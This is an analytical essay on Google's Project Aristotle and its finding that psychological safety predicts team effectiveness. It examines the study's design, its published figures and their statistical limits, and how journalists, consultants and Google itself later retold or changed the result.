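# Google's Project Aristotle and its finding that psychological safety predicts team effectiveness

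## What Google studied and how, 2012 to 2014

Project Aristotle was a study of about 180 teams at Google. The company's human resources department, called People Operations, began it in 2012 to find out why some teams did well and others didn't. In November 2015 Google announced that five features set its effective teams apart, and it put psychological safety first. Psychological safety is the belief, shared by a team's members, that the team is safe for interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. A New York Times Magazine article three months later made the study one of the best-known pieces of evidence on teamwork. Google never published the data or the statistical results. Outsiders know the design from the company's own guide, from posts and talks by its staff, and from journalists who interviewed them, and these accounts don't agree on every point.

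### The study of managers that came first

In 2006 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hired Laszlo Bock to run People Operations. A year later Bock hired Prasad Setty to lead People Analytics, a research group within it. The group became known for Project Oxygen, a study of managers whose history Garvin (2013) recounts in *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management*. Many Google engineers thought managers did more harm than good, and in 2002 the founders had tried doing without engineering managers for a few months. So in 2009 People Analytics began studying whether managers mattered, and its researchers set out to show that they didn't.

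The researchers first compared the top and bottom quarters of managers on employee survey scores and performance reviews, and even the low scorers seemed to be doing well. They found a difference only when they used multivariate statistics, which account for several factors at once. High-scoring managers lost fewer people from their teams, and their employees were happier. The researchers then held double-blind interviews with managers from both groups (presumably neither the interviewer nor the manager knew which group the manager was in). They spent several months coding the interviews and thousands of written comments, and produced a list of eight behaviours of good managers, including coaching people and not micromanaging them.

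People Analytics applied much of this approach to teams, and its staff have given two compatible reasons for doing so. Abeer Dubey, a People Analytics manager and a leader of Project Aristotle, spoke of employees who had a great manager but a team that had never clicked. The quotation appears in Rise With Drew's *The secret behind Google's most effective teams*, a blog post that draws on a book by the journalist Charles Duhigg. Brian Welle, a director of People Analytics, recalled in the World Economic Forum's *What Google has learned about effective teams and managers* (2016) that engineers kept asking what they could learn from the company's data about working together.

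Before the project began, Google's top executives had long believed that the best teams come from combining the best people, Duhigg (2016) reported in *What Google Learned From Its Quest to Build the Perfect Team*. They also held narrower beliefs, such as that introverts should be put together, but nobody at the company had checked whether any of this was true. In *The five keys to a successful Google team*, Julia Rozovsky (2015), who became a lead researcher on the project, made fun of the recipe she and her colleagues had expected to find, which combined a Rhodes Scholar, two extroverts, a PhD and an engineer good at a particular programming framework. Tamiru (2018), in *Team dynamics*, an account from Google's British office, recalls the hope of finding an algorithm that could predict how to assemble a perfect team.

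### Edmondson's concept and her survey

The idea that replaced this recipe was already in the academic literature. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson defined team psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk ...". She meant small risks such as asking for help or admitting an error. Someone who does either may look incompetent and be passed over for promotion. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesiveness, since members of a close-knit group can become less willing to disagree with one another.

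Her survey has seven statements, which each team member rates from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). One is "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Others are worded negatively, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Their scores are reversed, so a 2 counts as a 6 and a higher number always means more safety.

Each person has a score, but psychological safety is defined as a belief that a team shares. If one member feels safe and another is terrified, they share no such belief, and their average describes neither of them. Edmondson therefore checked that teammates agreed before taking the mean of their scores as the team's score. She used the intraclass correlation, which compares how far answers differ between teams with how far they differ among teammates. It is near zero when teammates agree no more than people from different teams do,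 and 1 when they agree perfectly. Among 427 members of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer, it was .39 for psychological safety, meaning that team membership accounted for roughly two fifths of the variation in people's answers. It was .03 for internal motivation, which there is no reason to expect teammates to share.

Google has been less precise about whether psychological safety belongs to a person or a team. An earlier version of its guide to the study, *Understand team effectiveness*, described it as an individual's perception of the consequences of taking a risk, "or a belief that a team is safe for risk taking". Only the second description could apply to a team as a whole. The guide includes no test of agreement like Edmondson's and doesn't explain how the researchers combined the answers of teammates who disagreed.

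### Choosing the teams and measuring their success

According to the current version of Google's guide, *Understand team effectiveness* (2015), the researchers began by defining a team. In what Google calls a work group, people report to the same manager and may meet now and then to hear news, but otherwise hardly need one another. Members of a team plan, solve problems and make decisions together on a specific project, and can't finish the work alone. An organisation chart doesn't show which groups are teams, so the researchers let the teams themselves say who depended on whom. The teams studied had three to fifty members, with a median of nine.

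With advice from executives around the world, the researchers picked 180 teams: 115 project teams in engineering and 65 "pods" in sales. They deliberately included both high and low performers. This is a sensible way to make differences visible, but if a sample is heavy with very good and very bad teams, any link between a team's habits and its success will tend to look stronger than it would among Google's teams at large.

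Success itself was harder to pin down. Google's leaders at first pushed for objective measures, and the researchers looked at lines of code, bugs fixed and customer satisfaction, among others. Every candidate had a flaw. More code isn't necessarily better code, and a team that fixes a great many bugs may have written them. In the end the researchers settled on four measures:

- executives' ratings of the team
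- the team leader's rating
- the members' own ratings
- sales against the quarterly quota

The three groups of raters used similar scales but judged teams by different criteria. When the researchers asked people to explain their ratings, executives talked about results, such as sales figures or product launches. Team members put the team's culture first. Leaders fell in between and talked about ownership, vision and goals.

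Google treats this range of measures as a strength because each makes up for what another lacks, and that's partly right. But sales quotas apply only to the sales pods, so for the 115 engineering teams, nearly two thirds of the sample, every measure of effectiveness was someone's opinion. Also, if members call a team effective because they like its culture, their answers to a survey question about its culture will predict their ratings almost by definition. The executives' ratings and the quota are more informative here because they come from outside the team or from its accounts.

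### The inputs and the models

The researchers wanted to test whether team composition (personality, skills, demographics) and the experience of working with one's teammates might explain why some teams did better than others. They conducted hundreds of interviews with leaders, again double-blind, about what made teams effective. Tamiru mentions that they coded more than 170,000 words.

The larger source was survey data that Google already had. The researchers drew over 250 items from the annual employee survey and from gDNA, the company's long-running study of its employees' work and lives, and added data on tenure, level and location. In one item on skills, employees reported whether they were good at getting past roadblocks. In one on personality, modelled on the standard Big Five inventory, they reported whether they saw themselves as reliable workers, and in another, adapted from an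 empathy questionnaire, whether they took no interest in other people's problems. The sample item on group dynamics was "I feel safe expressing divergent opinions to the team."

That last item is very close to Edmondson's concept, so the researchers seem to have had something like a measure of psychological safety, whether or not they were looking for one. That measure was not her seven-item scale, however. Google reprints all seven of her statements in the guide but doesn't say whether members of the 180 teams answered them.

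The researchers then ran more than 35 statistical models on hundreds of variables. Such a model is an equation that predicts an outcome, such as the executives' rating, from a set of inputs and estimates how much each input contributes when the others stay fixed. Google hasn't specified the equations. To count as important, a factor had to be linked to several outcome measures, including both ratings and numbers, appear in different kinds of teams, and show "consistent, robust statistical significance". This means that chance alone would rarely produce a link as strong, and that the link held from one model to the next.

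Some such filter was necessary. If none of 250 inputs had anything to do with effectiveness, about a dozen would still look significant for any single outcome at the usual threshold, which lets through one false result in twenty. A fluke is much less likely to appear again for a second outcome and in a second kind of team, so the first two tests help to screen out flukes. It is difficult to judge how much they help, because the outcomes weren't independent and Google hasn't disclosed how many inputs passed, or how narrowly others failed. An executive and a team leader rating the same team, for example, will know many of the same facts about it.

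### From composition to norms

The researchers found little support for the favoured explanation, that a team's success depended on who was on it. Duhigg gives the fullest account of the search. The researchers reviewed half a century of academic work on teams, which according to his book reached conflicting conclusions, and then looked for patterns in the make-up of Google's own teams. They checked whether teammates had similar hobbies or schooling, whether they saw each other outside the office, how long the team had lasted, and whether the balance of men and women made a difference. They also drew diagrams of teams with overlapping membership. They found no pattern that held across teams. "The 'who' part of the equation didn't seem to matter," Dubey told Duhigg. Some of the best teams were groups of friends, while others were near-strangers outside meetings. Two teams could have almost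 the same members and perform very differently.

While they were stuck, Rozovsky and her colleagues kept coming across research on group norms, the mostly unwritten rules that govern how people behave together. They searched the data they had already collected for places where people mentioned an "unwritten rule" or the team's culture, and found many. On some teams people, including the leader, constantly interrupted each other, while other leaders made everyone wait their turn. Some teams celebrated birthdays and others got straight down to business. After studying over a hundred groups for more than a year, the researchers concluded that norms were the key to a team's success. But they had found dozens of norms that might matter, and the norms of one successful team often contradicted those of another.

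According to Duhigg, the researchers only then found Edmondson's concept of psychological safety in academic papers, and "it was as if everything suddenly fell into place". They saw remarks from their interviews in a new way. One engineer had praised a team leader for creating a safe space to take risks, while another had described a leader who panicked over small issues and kept trying to take control. These remarks illustrate the concept well but are poor evidence that it affects performance, because Duhigg writes that the researchers "estimated" that the first engineer's team was among Google's accomplished groups and "presumed" that the second's did not perform well.

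So the researchers adopted their leading explanation after they had examined the data. A hypothesis stated in advance can fail, as the one about composition did, and as the claim that managers don't matter had in Project Oxygen. But data that suggested an explanation can't also test it independently, and the natural remedy is to test it on new teams. If the researchers turned to norms after studying about a hundred groups and ended with 180, they might have had enough new teams to do this, but neither Duhigg nor Google describes such a test.

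Edmondson had published the concept, with a survey to measure it, more than a decade earlier, so nobody at Google invented it to fit the results. That weakens the objection, as does Google's guide, which describes the researchers testing composition and dynamics side by side, without changing course midway. Google's account may be a tidier version of the same events. Rozovsky, Tamiru and Welle all confirm that the team expected composition to be the answer, which favours Duhigg's version, though he was writing a story and had a narrative reason to include a change of direction.

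### Where the accounts differ

The reported number of teams also varies by source. The Associated Press's *Google searches itself to build more productive teams* (Mendoza and Liedtke, 2015) gives a higher count than Google's guide, and the World Economic Forum's *Google's secret to building a better team* (2016) gives a lower one.

| Account | Teams | Duration | What the "250" were |
|---|---|---|---|
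| Rozovsky | more than 180 | over two years | attributes of teams |
| Mendoza and Liedtke | more than 200 | two years | – |
| Duhigg | 180, quoting Dubey | almost three years by late 2014 | – |
| World Economic Forum | more than 100 | several years | – |
| Google (guide) | 180 | – | survey items |
| Tamiru | more than 200 | – | inputs on dynamics and composition |

Most of these discrepancies are probably harmless. The guide's total of 180 deserves the most trust because it is the only one with a breakdown. "More than 200" may be a confusion with the 200-odd interviews that Rozovsky reports. Dubey repeated Rozovsky's figures in the abstract of a later talk, Harvard's *Google's Project Aristotle* (2018), but Google's *Following the data* (2025) gives only "hundreds". The durations are consistent if work began early in 2012 and ran until late 2014, when Rozovsky and her colleagues started presenting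 their findings inside the company. Tamiru counts three outcome measures and the guide counts four, most likely because she left out the sales quota.

The disagreement over the 250 matters more, because a team attribute could be something anyone can look up, such as the team's size or share of engineers, while a survey item is one employee's answer about themselves or their colleagues. If the 250 were mostly survey items, as the guide indicates, then much of Project Aristotle compared what people said about their teams with how good they, their leaders and their executives said those teams were.

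## What Google reported in November 2015, and what its figures can show

On 17 November 2015 Google shared its findings with the Associated Press, and Rozovsky published a short post about them the same day. Who is on a team, she wrote, matters less than how the members work together. She named five dynamics that set Google's successful teams apart from the rest and attached a question to each:

- Psychological safety: can members take risks without feeling insecure or embarrassed?
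- Dependability: can they count on one another for good work, on time?
- Structure and clarity: are the team's goals, roles and plans clear?
- Meaning: is the work personally important to each of them?
- Impact: do they believe that the work matters?

Rozovsky added that people who could answer yes to all five were probably on a high-performing team. She called psychological safety "far and away the most important" and said it underpinned the other four. Her example was someone who has lost track of what a project is for. That person can ask, and risk looking like the only one who doesn't know, or carry on without knowing. A team whose members are afraid to ask will be less clear about its goals, so a lack of safety also weakens structure and clarity.

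The example is plausible, but it doesn't establish that safety underpins the rest. Clear roles could just as easily make people feel safe, since asking a question is less embarrassing when everyone knows whose job it is to answer. Rozovsky's two claims are also in some tension. If safety helps a team mainly by making its goals clearer and its members more dependable, then safety will predict little in a statistical model that holds clarity and dependability fixed. Google didn't report how strongly safety predicted effectiveness on its own, or how much of that link remained once the model included the other four dynamics. It would have needed both figures to support both claims.

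Google's longer guide lists eight variables, not mentioned in the post, that had no significant connection to effectiveness: whether teammates sat in the same office, whether they decided by consensus, how extroverted they were, how well they performed as individuals, their workload, their seniority, their tenure and the size of the team. Tamiru adds that a team's general intelligence and its number of top performers were poor indicators, because Google found both in some of its weakest teams as well as some of its best. Consensus, workload and a shared office describe how people work rather than who is on the team, so the results don't divide as neatly into "who" and "how" as Rozovsky's summary suggests.

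### The published numbers

Google put only a handful of its results into numbers, and one pair of them came out years after the post.

| Figure | Source | What Google left out |
|---|---|---|
| Executives gave a rating of "effective" twice as often where safety was higher | Rozovsky | the two rates |
| Sales teams' revenue varied by nearly 50% with the safety they reported | Dubey, in Mendoza and Liedtke | which teams it compared |
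| Sales teams high in safety beat their targets by 17%, and teams low in safety missed by up to 19% | Tamiru | where "high" and "low" begin |
| 3,000 people in 300 teams used the gTeams exercise in a year | Rozovsky | how many teams then changed anything |
| Teams that adopted a new norm gained 6% on safety and 10% on structure and clarity | Rozovsky | what happened in the other teams |

Rozovsky also wrote that people on psychologically safer teams were less likely to leave Google and more likely to use their teammates' diverse ideas, but she gave no figures for either.

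"Twice as often" could describe very different situations. If executives rated 45% of the less safe teams effective and 90% of the safer ones, safety would be a good guide to which teams succeed. If the rates were 5% and 10%, nine in ten of the safer teams would still not have earned that rating. Read literally, the post's sentence is also about individuals on safer teams, though the executives were presumably rating the teams.

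The sales figures are more concrete. Dubey's "nearly 50 percent", which Mendoza and Liedtke reported, may be the same result that Tamiru gives in another form, because a team at 117% of its sales target has sold 44% more, relative to target, than a team at 81%. But Tamiru's "up to" suggests that 19% was the worst shortfall among the less safe teams, while the 17% looks like an average. If so, the typical gap was smaller than 44%.

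None of these numbers is an effect size, a measure of how strongly two things are related that readers could compare with other studies. The usual one here would be a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The sales figures are consistent with very different correlations. Suppose the safer teams averaged 117% of target and the less safe ones 81%. If Google compared the top and bottom quarters of its sales teams, and the standard deviation of results (roughly, a team's typical distance from the average) was 60 percentage points, the correlation would be about 0.24, which is modest. If it compared the top and bottom halves, and the standard deviation was 30 points, the correlation would be about 0.75, which would be astonishingly high for a survey question.

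Google also hasn't published its models' coefficients, which would show how much the predicted outcome changes with each input, or its margins of error or data. It hasn't said how it weighted the four measures of effectiveness when it ranked the dynamics by importance. Pretty (2024), in *Project Aristotle*, an article from a consultancy, puts the variance explained at 43%, which would imply a correlation of about 0.66. That figure doesn't appear in Rozovsky's post, Google's guide or Tamiru's article.

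### Does safety produce success, or success produce safety?

Part of Google's result is close to circular, because team members judged effectiveness largely by culture, and psychological safety is part of culture. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the executives' ratings and the sales figures, so they are the best evidence Google released. However, Google may have released them because they were the most striking.

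Reports of psychological safety are still open to the halo effect, the tendency to describe a team's process favourably because people know its results are good. A sales team may remember its blunt arguments as openness after beating its quota, but as hostility after a bad quarter. The sales figures would be accurate in both cases, but they would have influenced how safe members said the team was.

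Success may also make a team safer, not just lead its members to remember it that way. A manager who is far ahead of target can more easily overlook a mistake. Or a third factor might produce both success and safety, such as an easy sales territory that brings in revenue and keeps the manager relaxed. Google acknowledges in its guide that its quantitative measures "lacked situational considerations".

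Leading Sapiens (2024) quotes Rozovsky as saying that psychological safety "actually drives performance", because people who feel safe learn by asking for help, admitting mistakes and trying new roles. This is a reasonable account of how safety could help, but success could also make teams safer, and a correlation can't show how much of the link runs in each direction. It would have helped to measure safety in teams with similar sales, then compare their sales in a later quarter. Google probably had the means to do this, since it had an annual survey and quarterly sales results, but it hasn't reported such an analysis.

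Chance is a less convincing explanation. At a 5% threshold, about 12 of the 250 variables would be linked to any one outcome by chance alone, but Google required a link with several outcomes. If a variable must be linked to two independent outcomes, the expected number of chance links falls below one (250 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.6). If the two outcomes always rise and fall together, the number stays at about 12. Google's case lies between these two, and the number falls further because a factor also had to appear in different kinds of teams.

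These tests do much less to rule out a halo effect. If people on successful teams describe everything about their teams more favorably, the resulting link will appear for several outcomes, in both engineering and sales, and with robust statistical significance.

### What "not significant" means

The claim that "who" matters less than "how" depends as much on the variables that failed as on the five that passed. A variable can fail because it has no effect or because the study couldn't detect its effect. To be significant at the usual threshold, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 with 180 teams, or about 0.24 with the 65 sales teams alone.

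Correlations at Google may also be smaller than elsewhere because of restriction of range, which weakens a correlation when everyone in the sample scores within a narrow band. Height helps in basketball, but it will predict little among players who are all about two metres tall. Google hires selectively on the sort of trait that its study found unimportant. Quartz's *Here's why you only have a 0.2% chance of getting hired* reports, citing Bock, that the company received about three million applications a year and hired 7,000 people, or one applicant in 428. The World Economic Forum's *13 qualities Google looks for in job candidates* (2015) includes high "cognitive ability", which Bock wanted because bright, curious people who can learn are more likely to find new solutions.

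A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between ability and results in an unselected workforce, u is the fraction of the normal spread in ability that remains after hiring, and r′ is the correlation researchers would find inside the company. Google hasn't published these figures, so the numbers here are illustrative. If r is 0.30 and u is 0.40, then r′ = 0.12 / √0.9244, or about 0.12, which is below the threshold even with all 180 teams.

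| Spread in ability left after hiring | Correlation inside the company | Chance of a significant result, 180 teams | Chance of a significant result, 65 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 98% | 68% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 83% | 41% |
| 40% | 0.12 | 39% | 17% |

If 40% of the spread in ability were left, Google would more likely than not have missed a real effect of ability. But 40% is a severe assumption. If ability follows a bell curve, a company that ranked its applicants perfectly by ability and hired the top one in 428 would still keep just over a quarter of the applicants' spread. No real hiring process measures ability nearly that well, and Google was also selecting for other things. But people who apply to Google probably differ less in ability than workers in general, which narrows the range before hiring begins. If 70% of the spread were left, 180 teams would usually have been enough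 to detect the effect, but 65 would not.

Selection can also inflate correlations, and Google deliberately included a mix of high and low performers, which widened the range of results. If that made the spread in performance one and a half times as large as among all Google teams, the same formula (with u = 1.5) would turn a true correlation of 0.30 into 0.43. The mix would have inflated the correlations for both safety and ability, so it can't explain why safety mattered more in Google's results. It also makes the failure to find an effect of ability somewhat more informative.

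The finding on individual performance is the oddest of the eight, because a sales team's revenue is largely the sum of what its members sell. The way Google measured individual performance may explain it. If managers grade people mainly against their own teammates, every team's average is about the same, however talented the team is, and an average that hardly varies can't predict much. Google's guide doesn't say where its measure came from.

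Even a reliable null result wouldn't show that "who" matters less than "how". With 180 teams, a correlation of 0.20 is significant and one of 0.12 isn't, but chance could easily produce the difference between them. Comparing the two kinds of factor requires their effect sizes. Two biases also favour Google's conclusion. The halo effect influences people's opinions of their team, which makes dynamics look more important, and selective hiring makes skills and personality look less important.

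The guide is more careful here than the publicity. It warns that the eight variables may well matter elsewhere, and cites research that found advantages in teams of fewer than ten. In the Associated Press interview, Dubey asked whether the results were "a Google truth or a universal truth", and answered that he and his colleagues felt they were "fungible". He seems to have meant that they would hold at other companies.

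### The gTeams exercise

Google was already acting on the results when it announced them. In the gTeams exercise, team members spent ten minutes rating statements about the five dynamics, such as "If I make a mistake on our team, it is not held against me." That statement is nearly the reverse of an item in Edmondson's survey. The team leader received combined, anonymous scores and discussed them with the team, often with someone from People Operations in the room. Teams also received advice suited to their results. Some then adopted a new norm, such as having each person start every meeting by describing a risk they had taken in the past week.

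The gains of 6% and 10% come from these teams. They are the post's only figures on an attempt to change anything, but they are weak evidence that the attempt worked. The teams chose to act, so they may have had keener members or better leaders than other teams. Some probably acted because they had scored badly, and unusually bad scores tend to improve whatever anyone does. People who had just agreed in front of their colleagues to make the team safer may also have felt that they ought to report progress.

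Rozovsky mentions no control group. Google could easily have created one by randomly choosing half of the 300 teams to use gTeams at once and having the others start six months later. She also reports improvement only in the teams' survey scores, not in their performance. The gain was larger for structure and clarity than for safety, which is curious because the one norm she describes is about taking risks. Other teams may have adopted norms about goals and roles, or people may have felt better about their team in general. Rozovsky does report that teams valued having a framework and an occasion to talk about these things, and since the conversation takes so little time, it may be worth having even if its exact effects are unknown.

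### An exchange in 2023

Several of these objections came up in May 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Severin (2023), in *Psychological safety as the yardstick of good EA movement building*, a post in the series *Crafting the Community*, argued that local groups were wrong to drop social events in favour of career programmes. Severin wrote that people who feel safe around one another start projects of their own. Severin's evidence for this was Project Aristotle, which Severin admitted to citing "over and over again".

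One commenter replied that Google's employees are nearly all close to the top in intelligence and conscientiousness, so differences in these traits could predict little there. The commenter also suspected that some of the five dynamics were individual traits under another name. For example, a dependable team may just be a team of conscientious people. Researchers who study organisations also have a professional bias towards finding that norms and management matter.

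Linch, who worked at Google in 2018 and 2019, disagreed with part of this. Google's engineers hadn't struck Linch as especially sociable or hard-working. Linch argued that results from Google might apply quite well to effective altruists if they are as highly selected as Google's staff. Linch also pointed out that intelligence researchers have an equal interest in finding that intelligence matters, so accusations of bias don't settle the question. The person who replied accepted most of these points but held that almost everyone at Google is in the top tenth of the population for conscientiousness, and that people who doubt this are comparing themselves with the most driven people they know. The argument about restricted range depends on how much Google's employees vary, and nobody in the exchange had data on that.

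Another commenter criticized the study more directly, arguing that its result was nearly a tautology because Google had defined success partly as good culture. The commenter also argued that descriptions of a team's process are really descriptions of its outcomes. For example, a manager who rejects an idea is said to be stifling people if the idea later proves brilliant, but giving useful feedback if it proves foolish. The commenter cited a review of healthcare studies with mixed results, and wrote that Google had apparently never released any quantitative results, perhaps because they were unimpressive. One person replied that they could no longer count the study as evidence.

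The commenter was wrong about the numbers, since Google had published several in 2015. Its sales figures count against the commenter's further guess that sales don't correlate particularly well with psychological safety, but they don't refute it. They are compatible with a correlation as low as 0.24, or lower still if the 19% was a worst case.

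## How the finding was retold, 2016 to 2026

In the article that made Project Aristotle famous, published on 25 February 2016, Duhigg built his case largely from stories and from a laboratory study unconnected to Google. He included none of the performance figures that Google had released three months earlier. Many later accounts attribute his additions to Google.

### Rozovsky's two groups and the imagined teams

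Duhigg begins with Rozovsky at Yale's business school, before she worked for Google. The school assigned her to a study group whose members competed to lead it and criticised one another's ideas, and she was always on guard against making mistakes. She also joined a business competition team whose members joked, chatted before starting work and felt free to suggest anything, including a nap room to replace a campus snack shop. The team won a competition with its plan for a tiny gym. Rozovsky couldn't see why two groups of bright, outgoing people had turned out so differently.

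The story shows what psychological safety feels like, but it isn't evidence from Project Aristotle. It also doesn't show that team composition is unimportant, because the two groups had different mixes of people. The study group's members had gone to similar colleges and worked at similar firms, while the competition team included an army officer and the director of a health charity. Rozovsky had also chosen the competition team herself, and people who choose to work together may get on better regardless of their norms.

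Duhigg then turns to Google's failed search for patterns and its shift to group norms, and these parts of the article do come from the study. He reports that psychological safety mattered most, and covers clear goals and dependability in one sentence. Before giving that result, he asks readers to choose between two imaginary teams, and recommends the second. Team A's members are exceptionally smart, speak at length on what they know best and stick to the agenda. Team B mixes successful executives with middle managers who have achieved little, and its members interrupt, wander off the subject and stay behind to gossip.

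### The study of collective intelligence

His evidence for that advice comes from a different paper, *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), in which 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The researchers therefore gave each group a single score, which they called collective intelligence by analogy with the general intelligence of individuals. In the first of the paper's two studies, the score correlated at 0.52 with how well 40 groups then played checkers against a computer.

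They also looked for what might explain the score. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict it, but these did:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with collective intelligence |
|---|---|
| Unevenness in how often members spoke | −0.41 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |

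Some of the groups wore badges that recorded who was speaking. Social sensitivity was each member's score on a test in which they looked at photographs of people's eyes and judged what those people were thinking or feeling.

Duhigg picks out equal turn-taking and social sensitivity, leaves out the share of women, and concludes that the right norms raise a group's intelligence. But social sensitivity, as the researchers measured it, is a trait that people bring to a group. So four of the five features in the table describe who is in the group, and only turn-taking describes how its members behave together. Woolley and colleagues concluded that collective intelligence depends on both. Duhigg uses the study to support Google's result, but that conclusion fits poorly with Google's claim that composition hardly matters. Google had asked employees about empathy, but didn't list it among its five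 dynamics or the eight variables that made no significant difference.

Duhigg connects the two studies in one sentence, writing that psychologists "sometimes colloquially refer to" turn-taking and social sensitivity as aspects of psychological safety. He doesn't name a psychologist who does, and Woolley and colleagues don't mention psychological safety in their paper. The connection is plausible, since people who fear ridicule will probably speak less. But a strict chair can get equal contributions from a frightened team, and someone who feels safe may have little to add.

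Some evidence also counts against the connection. *Can we measure collective intelligence in teams?* (Biller, 2019), a summary of Woolley's research, lists psychological safety among the factors that did not correlate with collective intelligence. Biller gives no figures, and safety may matter less among people brought together for a few hours than among colleagues who depend on one another for promotion. Still, Woolley's later review for the OECD, *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, doesn't include safety among the main drivers of collective intelligence.

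Researchers have since disputed whether collective intelligence is a single thing. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the original data in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and found that it did not support the basic premise, according to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017). Credé argued that group performance depends on too many things, such as leadership and communication, for one general factor to predict it. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, but acknowledged that researchers still disagree about what collective intelligence consists of.

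The outcome of this dispute affects Duhigg's advice about how teams should talk, which is based on correlations with the disputed score, but it doesn't affect Google's result.

### Matt Sakaguchi's team

Duhigg's article describes Matt Sakaguchi, a manager at Google who approached the researchers after one of their presentations. On his previous team, which had low psychological safety, a senior engineer had talked constantly and everyone had been afraid to disagree with him. Sakaguchi had recently taken over a new team and wanted it to go better, so the researchers gave him a survey to gauge its norms.

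He thought the new team was strong, and Duhigg doesn't report a low score for safety. The middling to poor scores were on whether people understood the team's role and whether their work had an impact. These match two of Google's other dynamics, "structure and clarity" and "impact".

Sakaguchi took the team off site to discuss the results and asked everyone to share something personal. He went first and told them he had stage 4 cancer. A colleague then described her own health problems, and another talked about a painful breakup. When they turned to the survey, they found it easier to be honest about what had been bothering them. Sakaguchi agreed to explain better how their work fitted into Google's larger mission, and the team agreed to try harder to notice when someone felt excluded.

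The first of these agreements addresses the weak scores directly, and a manager could make it without any personal disclosure. The disclosures may well have helped the team talk, as its members believed, but Duhigg doesn't report a second survey or any change in the team's performance. Sakaguchi himself connected Google's research with getting people to open up about their struggles, and Duhigg says explicitly that the research contained no such instruction to managers.

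That qualification soon disappeared. In March 2016 the World Economic Forum introduced the same story by saying that Sakaguchi was keen to put Project Aristotle's findings into practice. Readers could easily conclude that Google had found personal disclosure to be effective, though Google hadn't tested this.

### Edmondson's reaction

Edmondson was delighted that other people had done the study. In an interview transcribed in Lean Blog's *Amy Edmondson on Psychological Safety* (2020), she said she had expected Google's employees to be too smart and too accomplished to hold back. She said she was "thankfully dead wrong" and called the result "quite a stunning confirmation" of her work. Her surprise is reasonable, because if everyone at Google had felt equally safe, safety couldn't have predicted which teams did well.

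However, Edmondson also described safety as "the single factor" that explained differences in performance, whereas Google named five. She isn't a disinterested judge of the study. The concept is hers, and she has done paid consulting for Google, which she disclosed in a 2025 article, according to Psych Safety's *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*.

Edmondson's first reaction may have been less happy. Holly Ransom's *Amy Edmondson's Psychological Safety Principles Every Leader Needs* recounts a London talk in which Edmondson recalled reading about Google's big discovery in the New York Times. She had a sinking feeling because she had published the idea 17 years earlier. But Google had credited her, and the publicity brought her work to a much larger audience.

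### Google's own change of wording

Google has also changed how it describes the result. People were still quoting the older text of its guide in May 2023, and Addy Osmani's *Effective Engineering Teams* repeated part of it that November. By December 2025, Google had posted new text online.

| Part of the guide | Older text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of psychological safety | first of five, and "by far the most important" | first of five |
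| Who stays longer, brings in more revenue and gets better ratings | people on teams with "higher psychological safety" | people on teams with "a stronger team culture" |
| A question for workshops | "Why is psychological safety so important?" | "Why is taking risks so important?" |
| Closing tips for managers | three on safety, including asking the group for its opinions | none on safety |

Google's page still lists the dynamics "in order of importance" with safety at the top, and includes Edmondson's definition, her seven survey statements and her three suggestions for making a team safer. In March 2026 Google republished the page and wrote in an editor's note that it had "preserved this content as a record of our findings". Google didn't mention in the note that the wording had changed, and it hasn't given a reason for the change.

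The change matters most for the figures, because Google now links its 2015 result on executives' ratings to team culture, a much broader idea, without explaining how the researchers measured culture or whether they did a new analysis. The new wording also makes the result look more circular, because team members had told the researchers that culture was what they meant by effectiveness. Unless Google publishes an analysis of team culture, the older wording is the better guide to what the researchers found.

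### Figures without a source

Other writers have added numbers. In *Google spent two years studying 180 teams*, Tosini says that psychologically safe teams outperformed others by 27%, and attributes this to Google's internal data. She doesn't link to a source or explain what the 27% measures. The figure doesn't appear in either version of Google's guide or in Duhigg's article. Tosini also cites an estimate by the polling company Gallup that employee turnover would fall by 27% if twice as many people felt that their opinions counted. Someone may have confused the two figures, but this is a guess.

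The study's supposed budget varies even more. Bolger's *What Google Learned After Studying 200 Teams for Two Years*, an article for a company that sells leadership training, puts it at $15 million. The ICE Community puts it at $80 million, and a Royal Australian Air Force article describes a "multi-million-dollar study". Google's guide gives no cost. The idea of a large budget may have started with Duhigg, who wrote that Google had spent "untold millions of dollars" over a decade on measuring its employees' lives, but he was describing all of the company's research on its staff, of which Project Aristotle was one part. $80 million would come to more than $440,000 for each of the 180 teams, which is hard to believe of a study that relied heavily on surveys Google had already conducted.

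Writers have also attributed material from Duhigg's article to Google. Tosini writes that equal turn-taking and social sensitivity appeared consistently on Google's highest-performing teams, and LeaderFactor's *What you need to know about Project Aristotle* also presents them as Google's findings. Tosini adds that, according to the project's data, a team of "A-players" who don't feel safe will consistently lose to "B-players" who trust one another. Google has released no such comparison. The claim closely resembles Duhigg's example of Team A and Team B, which he made up to illustrate a point. Tosini also warns readers that the study relied on self-reports and that Google is an unusual company, so even fairly careful writers repeat these errors.

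### From learning to comfort

In *If your team is happy, are you doing a good job?* (2026), Charity Majors, who writes about managing software engineers, argues that the meaning of psychological safety has shifted too. She gives Project Aristotle some credit for turning the technology industry's attention from brilliant, difficult individuals to teams. But she argues that people have forgotten that safety matters because it helps a team learn and therefore perform better, and that many now take it to mean they should never have to feel bad at work. She has seen people complain that layoffs, a missed promotion or constructive feedback had damaged their psychological safety.

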